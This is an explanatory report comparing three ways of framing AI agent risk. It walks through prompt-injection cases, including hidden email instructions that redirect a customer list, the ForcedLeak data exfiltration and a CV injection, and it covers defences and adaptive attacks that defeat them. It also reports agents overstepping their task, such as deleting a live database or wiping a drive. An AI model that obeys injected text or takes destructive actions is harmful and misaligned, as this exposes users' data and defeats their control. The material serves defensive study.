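# How the choice of threat framing shapes which AI agent safety controls get built

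## What a threat framing is and the three compared here

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and then acts on what they return. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as searching a database, running a command on a server or sending an email. The paper's examples include coding agents that run shell commands, assistants that send and delete mail, browser agents that fill in web forms and wallet agents that sign transfers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that people oversee an agent much less often than it acts. An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it, whereas a reader can usually catch a chatbot's mistake on the screen.

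Organisations that deploy agents cannot build every safeguard at once, and they disagree about where the danger lies. Some locate it in hostile text that steers the agent, others in the model's own mistakes, and others in the data the agent can reach. Each position is a threat framing, a statement of what kind of problem agent risk is. The framing determines which cause to look for, which asset to protect and which team is responsible.

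### One leak and three possible repairs

In an invented example, a company's sales staff use an agent with access to their email and the customer database. An employee asks the agent to send Dana Marsh the September files. That evening, the mail log shows that a list of 800 customers, with their addresses and order histories, went to someone outside the company who had no right to see it. The log records the recipient and the attachment but not the reason the list was sent.

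Suppose first that Marsh is a colleague in finance who needs the list. While searching the inbox for Marsh's address, the agent read an email from a stranger. A line in the email, in white type on a white background, said that Marsh had a new address and that all files should go there. The model followed the line as if it were an instruction. The company could guard against what the agent reads, either by stripping such text from incoming mail or by barring the agent from writing to new addresses once it has read a stranger's message.

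In another version of this case, there is no stranger. The address book lists two people called Dana Marsh, one in finance and one at a freight company, and the model picks the wrong one. A filter on incoming mail would find nothing, because nobody planted anything. The company needs a model that detects the ambiguity and asks for clarification, or a check on the recipient before the message goes out.

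In a third version, the employee did mean the Dana Marsh at the freight company, who was waiting for September's delivery schedules. The agent opened the shared folder called "September" and attached its contents. Months earlier, somebody had saved the customer list in that folder and left it open to the whole company, including the agent's account. The address was correct and the agent interpreted the request reasonably. Here the company has to move the list and narrow the folder's permissions.

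The three fixes only partly overlap. If the agent had shown the employee the recipient's address and waited for approval, the employee would probably have caught the freight company in the second version and might have caught the unfamiliar address in the first. In the third, the screen would have shown the address the employee had in mind. Narrower folder permissions would have prevented only the third leak. Real incidents are ambiguous in the same way. Wang and colleagues observe that when an agent deletes a database, the cause may be the model's carelessness, overly broad permissions or a misreading of the task. Each cause calls for a different fix, and public reports rarely establish which one was responsible.

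Each repair is a control, meaning a technical or organisational safeguard. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *security control* as a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. All three repairs fit this description because the leak breached confidentiality every time. The white line in the first version is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is an indirect prompt injection because it arrived in content that the agent read while working.

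The folder repair applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. NIST's *least privilege* entry extends the rule to every entity in a system, human or not. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the rule's main benefit is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", and mentioned improper use of privileges only afterward. Least privilege therefore doesn't belong to any single framing. In the first two versions of the invented case, the agent needed the customer list for its task, so the rule would have helped only if the company had also restricted the addresses the agent could write to.

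### How a framing differs from a threat model, a taxonomy and a cause

The concept of framing comes from research on news and politics. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". He wrote that people who frame an issue do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example is American news coverage of the Cold War, in which journalists treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed US support for the other side.

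Entman's four elements also apply to the invented leak. A security engineer might define it as an attack, trace it to the stranger's email, blame the attacker and recommend a filter. A data protection officer looking at the same log might define it as a failure of custody, trace it to the folder, blame whoever left it open and recommend a review of permissions. A threat framing adds a fifth element, the team that has to carry out the remedy, because a remedy inside a company needs a budget and staff.

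Entman also held that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. The engineer's account never mentions the folder, so a manager who reads only that account has no reason to ask who opened it. He also cautioned that a frame researchers find in a text may not influence the people who read it. We therefore need evidence, including experiments on framing, to determine whether framings change what companies build.

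An outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, led to a public dispute of this kind. In February 2026, according to the trade publication TechTarget, the *Financial Times* cited an anonymous source who said that Kiro, a coding agent used inside the company, had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the interruption, which affected one service in one region in December 2025, came from "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can choose a destructive step and also hold permissions it should not have, but the first suggests working on the agent's judgement and the second suggests correcting a role's permissions. Amazon supplies Kiro, so it also had a commercial interest in the second account.

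Three related terms are easy to confuse with a framing. One is the threat model, an explicit account of a system's assets, its attackers, their powers and the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the activity as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something such as an application or a piece of data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes an attacker model, the external-content adversary, that would closely fit the first version of the leak. This adversary controls material that a system may later retrieve, such as web pages, PDFs or emails, and the survey matches it with defences that include source allowlists and least privilege. The model doesn't cover the second version,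 in which nobody attacked. An analyst who begins with a threat model in this sense has already adopted part of a framing, because the method starts from an adversary.

A risk taxonomy sorts possible failures into classes, and it becomes a framing once somebody uses it to rank them. The taxonomy in Syed and colleagues has five headings (safety, alignment, transparency, privacy and governance). Its examples include an agent that executes code injected by an attacker, an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old", and personal data that reaches a third-party search service. Those examples come close to the three versions of the leak, but the taxonomy doesn't set an order of priority among them. Its severity ratings don't provide one either, since Syed and colleagues describe them as illustrative judgements that nobody has validated empirically. *The Agent Incident Registry*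 (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, similarly treats the Agentic Top 10, a well-known industry list from the security non-profit OWASP, as an index of mechanisms and not as a score of severity or an estimate of real-world risk.

An incident cause, finally, is a finding about one event. It depends on rules for choosing among several true answers, so it is less neutral than it looks. Wang and colleagues had language models assign a single root cause to each incident they had collected and told them to choose the cause closest to the agent's decision when more than one fitted. Under their definitions, the first version of the leak would count as "untrusted instruction" and the second as "wrong target", which explicitly includes a wrong recipient. The third is harder to place because no label names an over-shared folder. The nearest is "unchecked authority", which applies when no other label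 does and the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step without the limits that a human process would impose. An investigator who used this scheme would record the agent's step and could overlook the person who set the permissions. That is reasonable in a study of agents' decisions but less so in a company deciding what to repair.

Coders label incidents differently even when they have written definitions. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel 72 incidents of real-world harm without showing it the earlier labels. Its labels matched the earlier ones on whether an attacker was present in 66 incidents, and on the root cause in 55. Counts of root causes are therefore less reliable than counts of incidents with an attacker.

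### The three framings side by side

| Framing | Presumed cause | Asset protected | Responsible team | Typical control | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input security | Hostile text that the agent reads and obeys | The owner's command over the agent | Security | Filters on incoming text; limits on actions after the agent reads untrusted content | Attacks fail, including those designed around the defence |
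| Model reliability | A wrong decision by the model, with no hostile party | The correct outcome of the task | AI engineering or product | Checks on actions; repeated testing; confirmation before risky steps | The agent completes the task correctly and without harm in nearly all runs |
| Data governance | Data within the agent's reach that its task does not call for | The data and the people they describe | Data, privacy and compliance | Classification; access rules; limits on purpose | Every record within reach has an owner, a label and an approved use |

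In the last row, data governance means the rules and tools that determine which data exist, how the organisation classifies them, who may use them and for what purpose.

The column of teams is inferred from who normally operates each kind of control, and practice is less orderly. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM. Fifteen described taking limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their own job. One said "I'm the tech guy", took responsibility only for technical reproducibility, and left the rest to the organisation. Another developer's team had to look for workarounds for a known vulnerability in a tool it depended on, because the team responsible for the tool did not consider the vulnerability a priority. The interviews cover a single company, but they suggest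 that naming a responsible team is an important part of a framing, because otherwise a risk can go unaddressed.

The three framings also have different tests of success, and an agent can pass one while failing another. The invented company's agent might resist every planted instruction in a test and still choose the wrong Dana Marsh one time in fifty. Good records of ownership and approval would not reveal that error either. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that institutional governance frameworks establish that a firm has the roles, policies and controls to manage AI risk, but do not assess any particular deployed agent. Conversely, a high score for choosing recipients does not show who can open the folder. Even within the data framing, a safeguard against one kind of leak may not prevent another. Natanzi and Tang note that a defence against a model's memorising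 its training data will not help when a retrieval system returns documents too freely, and that access rules on retrieval will not protect secrets written into the agent's standing instructions.

The framings can overlap, because a single attack can involve all three presumed causes. A stranger plants an instruction, the model fails to recognise it as foreign, and excessive permissions allow the leak. A single control can also apply to more than one row of the table. A company mail system that refused to send files labelled as customer data to outside addresses would stop all three versions of the leak, provided that somebody had labelled the list correctly and the company could do without legitimate mailings of the same kind. The developers in Lee and colleagues' study mixed their safeguards. Fourteen described checks on whether the agent had acted correctly, eleven described filtering of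 data on its way in or out, and nine described access control. Lee and colleagues group the last two as security for data and tool use, a category that spans the table's first and third rows.

The three framings do not cover every threat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maps controls to agents that are "compromised, misused, or malfunctioning", and treats separately an agent that functions exactly as its engineers built it and effectively pursues a misaligned goal. Some practitioners would put excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than a task needs, ahead of all three causes.

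The remaining dispute is about priority. Of the 35 developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, 22 cited the engineering cost of safeguards as an obstacle, ten cited competition with business priorities and nine cited time pressure. Several also pointed out that restricting an agent's tools and data makes it less useful. A company that adopted every control in the table might therefore have little reason to run the agent. A security lead who puts prompt injection first and a data protection officer can agree that models make mistakes and that attacks occur, but they disagree about which control the company should pay for next and whose staff will have to maintain it.

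## Agent risk as an input-security problem

In the first version of the invented leak, one line in a stranger's email was enough to redirect a company's customer list. People who see agent risk mainly as input security treat that line as the typical case. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on in one stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text.
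2. Agents read content that strangers write, such as web pages, emails and shared files.
3. Whoever writes that content can therefore steer the agent.
4. The boundary to defend is therefore the input.

Few people dispute that a model receives instructions and data in a single stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between the two and only predicts the next token. Developers label the parts of a prompt, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model still processes the whole prompt as one sequence and that hostile text can imitate trusted text.

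Strangers also have many ways to put text in front of an agent. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Text entered in the description field of a web form for customer enquiries stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, and the agent then sent customer data to an outside server. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the server's domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses although its registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

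The step from steering to the input is the most contestable. The O'Reilly article calls input filters necessary but the input layer "the wrong perimeter", because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, while whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. In the article's example, ordinary code rejects a $1.2 million invoice because the agent's limit is $50,000, regardless of what text led the model to propose the payment. Much recent research follows the same reasoning. It still assumes that an attacker controls what the agent reads, but it enforces limits on what the agent does.

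### The comparison with SQL injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs query databases in the language SQL, and if a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places both attacks in an old family of flaws in which one channel carries commands and data with no structural boundary between them.

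The comparison helps because developers know how they fixed SQL injection. They adopted parameterised queries, which set the structure of a query before the visitor's text goes in, so the database can treat that text only as a value. They did this without getting much better at recognising malicious queries, which gives a buyer some reason to distrust a product that relies only on spotting malicious text.

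The comparison with SQL injection fails because parameterised queries depend on SQL's grammar, which a parser can enforce. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers with a background in web security to expect a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model, David C advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to look for another technology if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also likes the rule that a model processing somebody's text should hold only that person's privileges.

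Narisetty and colleagues agree that the separation can't be enforced inside the model, but they think ordinary code around the model can enforce it. They therefore see the SQL precedent as applying to the system as a whole, though not to the model itself.

### How researchers score a defence

Many published figures come from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It sets an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each setting also has attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The office suite has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 security cases. A later version has 949.

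AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. A low attack success rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that does nothing would score zero. Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the simulated mailboxes and accounts before and after it. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

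Fixed test sets quickly become outdated. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a selection of existing benchmark cases produced no successful attacks on an undefended agent running a recent model. Newly generated cases succeeded 17.5% of the time against the same agent. A zero success rate on the old cases is therefore not evidence that a defence works.

Scoring errors also matter once attack success rates approach zero. In one case described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent with a strong defence quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching wrongly counted this as a successful attack.

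### Filters, markers and training

The most direct response to the argument is to clean the input. A detector rejects content that looks like an injection, while a filter tries to remove the hostile part and pass on the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model as a filter. It receives the user's request together with the content, because many commands in ordinary text, such as the items on a to-do list, are harmless and an agent may need them. Averaged over several benchmarks, the filter cut attack success from over 40% to about 2% and reduced utility by about 1%. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test algorithmically optimised attacks, and they acknowledge that the most sophisticated attackers might get through.

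Filters and detectors make an agent less useful mainly when they raise false alarms, and the size of this effect varies widely. In the newly generated cases of *The Devil is in the Context*, a small classifier and PromptArmor, a tool that asks a large model to find the injection, both reduced attack success from 17.5% to 7.5%. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. Neither kind of tool guarantees protection, and a model that screens for injections can itself be manipulated by one. David C is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.

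Marking leaves the content in place and is meant to show the model where it begins and ends. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate the user's request from outside material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after that material. Wang, Li and colleagues found that both kept running time and token use within about ten percent of the undefended agent's, and that simple marking preserved utility but added little security. The markers are more tokens in the same stream, so the model can ignore them.

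Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from tools ranks below both. Two related training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, teach a model to follow the request and ignore commands in the data. Training adds little overhead when the agent runs, but it requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model has to rely on the supplier. Training also makes the model more likely to ignore injected commands but doesn't guarantee that it will. According to Narisetty and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model with an instruction hierarchy, followed existing attacks in roughly seven of ten cases on two benchmarks.

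Much of the confidence in these three approaches came from tests with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew each defence and adapted to it. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against spotlighting and sandwiching, success rates had been as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks but were above 95% for adapted attacks. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and participants found successful attacks in every scenario.

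These figures describe a worst case. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of the twelve defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, not to stop injections. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so their rates can't be compared with each other. A filter that stops careless attackers still prevents some incidents, but the results undermine any claim that a low rate on a fixed test set will hold against an attacker who studies the defence.

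### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

Other designs assume that some hostile text will fool a model, and limit what that model can then do. The simplest is the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never reads untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. In the invented leak, the planning model receives a request to send Dana Marsh the September files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds Marsh's address, finds the files and sends them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes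 the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value. The planning model never receives the stranger's hidden line, so the line can't add a step to the program.

The line can still change the quarantined model's answer. If that model returns the stranger's address as Marsh's, the program will send the list there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data that flows through it. To protect the data too, CaMeL tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags against security policies before each tool call. A policy could block the agent from sending customer records to an address that came from an outsider's email.

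Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports reruns of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when the checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. FIDES, a related system, labels data by trust and confidentiality and carries the labels along as the agent works. This kind of tracking depends on correct initial labels, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that in the deployed form of FIDES, data defaults to "trusted" if someone forgets to label it.

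Unlike filters, designs like these can support proofs. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to work out what several of them guarantee. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text, and counts the agent as secure if it leaks nothing that the twin would not also leak. An agent meets this definition if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently given up every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secret data. The restriction also rules out some ordinary tasks, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

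User approval can preserve that ability, but its security depends on how specific the approval is. Dongol shows that if the user gives general permission for the next email, an injected instruction can use up that permission by sending private data instead of the approved reply. If the user approves the exact message, the injected call can send only that message. Dongol also notes that a system that refuses every action trivially meets the security definition, so engineers have to measure usefulness separately.

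Estimates of CaMeL's effect on performance vary with the model. Narisetty and colleagues cite its original results with OpenAI's o3 model, in which the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found a much larger loss when it tested CaMeL and four other designs on 15 openly available models, most small enough to run on a single machine.

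| Defence | What the agent's model writes for it | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on permitted tool calls | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
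| CapLite | A plan, but no security rules | 28.1% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

Part of CaMeL's loss comes from small models that program badly. With eight of the 15 models, the program failed to run in more than 15% of cases. A mistake in a Progent policy can instead authorise the attack. Within one family of models, attack success under Progent even rose with model size, from 3.0% to 14.2%, because the larger models followed injected instructions more often and the policies they wrote did not make up for it.

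CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, derives its rules from the tool descriptions and fixes all consequential actions before the agent reads anything. A recipient, amount or destination must appear in the user's request, or the user must confirm it. None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded. In the invented case, the employee gave a name but no address, so CapLite would have required confirmation. CapLite does not restrict the wording of a message, so injected text can still influence it.

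All of these designs struggle when the agent is supposed to act on what it reads. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program according to its setup file wants the agent to follow the instructions in that file. Wang, Li and colleagues classified 41 papers on defences and judged that the systems in 34 of them could not handle such tasks. The five benchmarks they examined, including AgentDojo, contained no tasks of this kind, so they make any defence that works by ignoring content look better than it is. On a new benchmark that did contain them, Progent blocked nearly all attempts to make the agent call the wrong tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks. Progent also did little against attacks that left the choice of tool unchanged but corrupted a value or condition the agent relied on.

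Few researchers have yet tested these designs against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent this way on one small model. The defence cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used a single attack template and consider stronger, optimised attacks an open question. *APEX* (2026), which describes a system that compiles the user's request into a contract and checks each action against it, reports no successes under three adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues also report none in two smaller tests of attacks aimed at CapLite. These results are promising, but developers are not the best people to break their own defences, and nobody has given these designs the kind of independent test that Nasr and colleagues gave the filters.

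### Attack rates in 2026 and repeated attempts

Developers now publish some attack rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model. OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against the Sol version. Indirect attacks, which matter more for agents, succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure how often real deployments are breached.

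Anthropic's cards show that how often attacks succeed depends strongly on what the agent does. Citing the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Claude Opus 4.8 in May, VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attempts against a browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In that case, much of the protection came from software around the model rather than the model's training.

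Newer models have resisted attacks better in some settings. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5, says adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time with Fable 5 and 2.09% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice. The card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

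A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per try, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries, and the chance rises above 99.99% in 1,000 tries. Even at 0.05% per try, 1,000 tries give a 39% chance.

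Real attempts against one target are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The difference is probably because the average combines scenarios where attacks succeed easily with others where they hardly ever do. In the extreme case, where one target in a hundred always falls and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, but a thousand attempts against a single random target have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once.

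The formula does roughly apply, however, to an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies, because the chance that none of them is a weak target is again about 0.00004. Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since someone still refining an attack will tend to produce them before it works.

### Harm without an injected instruction

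Every defence described so far is designed to stop an attacker who controls something the agent reads. There is no attacker in the second version of the invented leak, where the agent picked the wrong Dana Marsh. CaMeL would tag the freight company's address as trusted because it came from the firm's own address book, and a policy that allowed mail to known business contacts would let the agent send it the customer list.

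The standard tests have the same gap. On an AgentDojo run without an attack, an agent that pays the wrong person gets the same score as one that pays nobody, because both failed the task. The undefended agents in Xu and colleagues' trials failed about 41% of their attack-free tasks, but that figure does not measure how many of the failures would have hurt anyone.

The troublesome instruction can also be one the agent wrote itself. Willison describes a report in which OpenAI found that some models in training had subverted themselves through compaction summaries, the notes an agent writes to condense its earlier work when its context window fills up. A defence that treats only outside content as suspect would let these notes through.

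The other omission is the legitimate user. Xu and colleagues assume that the user's request can be trusted, as do *APEX* and most work in this field. If a dishonest employee asks the agent to mail the customer list to a competitor, that request becomes the plan that the defence protects. An honest user can cause similar trouble by unknowingly pasting in hostile text, which gives that text the user's authority.

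Users also delegate authority on purpose. One AgentDojo task essentially asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which include making a payment. CaMeL's developers placed a successful attack on this task outside their threat model, and *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that much the same few cases remained in four independently built systems. It interprets these cases as the "semantic limit" of data-flow defences, because the user did ask the agent to obey the document. *APEX* excludes a similar case, in which the user authorises a reply based on an email thread and the attacker controls only the reply's content. Stopping that attack would require a task-specific policy written by someone who knows what the reply should never include.

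## Agent risk as a model-reliability problem

The model-reliability framing starts from cases like that of the wrong Dana Marsh. On this view, agents do harm mainly because the model misreads the task, the state of the system it is working on, or the consequences of its actions.

Agents have failed at ordinary tasks in several public incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent misread the task and bought a dozen for about $31. Another agent, assigned a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of a system used for testing), deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent ran a command that wiped the user's entire drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin.

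Permissions alone don't prevent harm from unreliable agents. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. A team that puts reliability first therefore works on improving the agent's decisions and on ways to undo them.

### Reliability, capability and security

Benchmarks usually measure capability, the average share of tasks an agent completes. Reliability concerns the pattern of its failures. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. The first always completes the same 60 tasks in a hundred and fails the other 40, while the second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A company can give the first agent the tasks it handles and keep people on the rest, but it can't safely give the second any task.

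Security deals with an opponent who looks for the worst possible input. An agent that errs on one phrasing in a million is very reliable for ordinary users but insecure against an attacker who knows that phrasing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves adversarial attacks out of its measurements and covers behaviour under "natural variation and incidental faults".

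Software engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition is hard to apply to agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the tasks and web pages an agent will encounter, and its operating conditions shift as the surrounding software changes. They therefore offer measurable proxies for reliability and do not claim to redefine the term.

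### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failed step ruins the task. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent would need 99.99% per step to complete 99% of such runs.

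*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length by the time a human would need to complete it. Ord's model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has succeeded so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in sixteen four-hour tasks.

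*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's revised conclusion that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Later analyses fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length *t* and *s* sets the time scale. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original constant hazard, and a lower κ gives a hazard that falls over the task. One analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. At κ = 0.7, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 32% of two-hour tasks and 16% of four-hour tasks.

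The average hazard can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step, and the other half 0.1%. The average hazard is about 5% at the first step. After 50 steps, almost all the surviving runs are on the easy tasks and the average hazard is about 0.15%, although the risk never changed within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that success rates across a set of tasks cannot show whether the hazard fell because of this change in the mix of tasks or because agents became more reliable.

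The steps of a run aren't independent either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the state and consequences of each decision carry over into later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely. Its manual analysis found a similar pattern in roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of failures on three agent benchmarks, although judging whether a single step was correct is subjective. If errors cluster like this, an average error rate of 1% per step leaves more than 37% of 100-step runs free of errors, but the remaining runs contain more errors each.

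The formula also treats every error as fatal, but agents sometimes recover. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on two benchmarks. Errors occurred in 79% of runs on one and 96% on the other, and the model later corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps. Larger models may do better. The 37% figure shows why small error rates matter in long tasks, but it doesn't predict how often a particular agent will fail.

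### Consistency over repeated runs

Researchers can avoid the assumption about steps by running the whole task several times. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 33%. A programmer who wants one good draft cares about pass@k, while a company whose agent issues refunds all day cares about pass^k.

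Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the scores over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures how consistent the outcomes are, not how good they are. If two agents each have a 60% success rate overall, one that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1, while one that succeeds in 60% of its runs on every task would score about 0.04.

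In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported a range of 30% to 75% from the first draft. That range is too low because an earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. With the corrected formula, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87.

The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 simulated airline-service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others that contained errors. Twelve metrics fall under four dimensions:

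| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, comparing outcomes, actions and cost | Agents that can solve a task often fail it on another run |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats | Most models handle faults well, but rewording still causes failures |
| Predictability | The agent's own confidence rating, from 0 to 100, after each task | Average confidence is more accurate than before, but often fails to identify the failed tasks |
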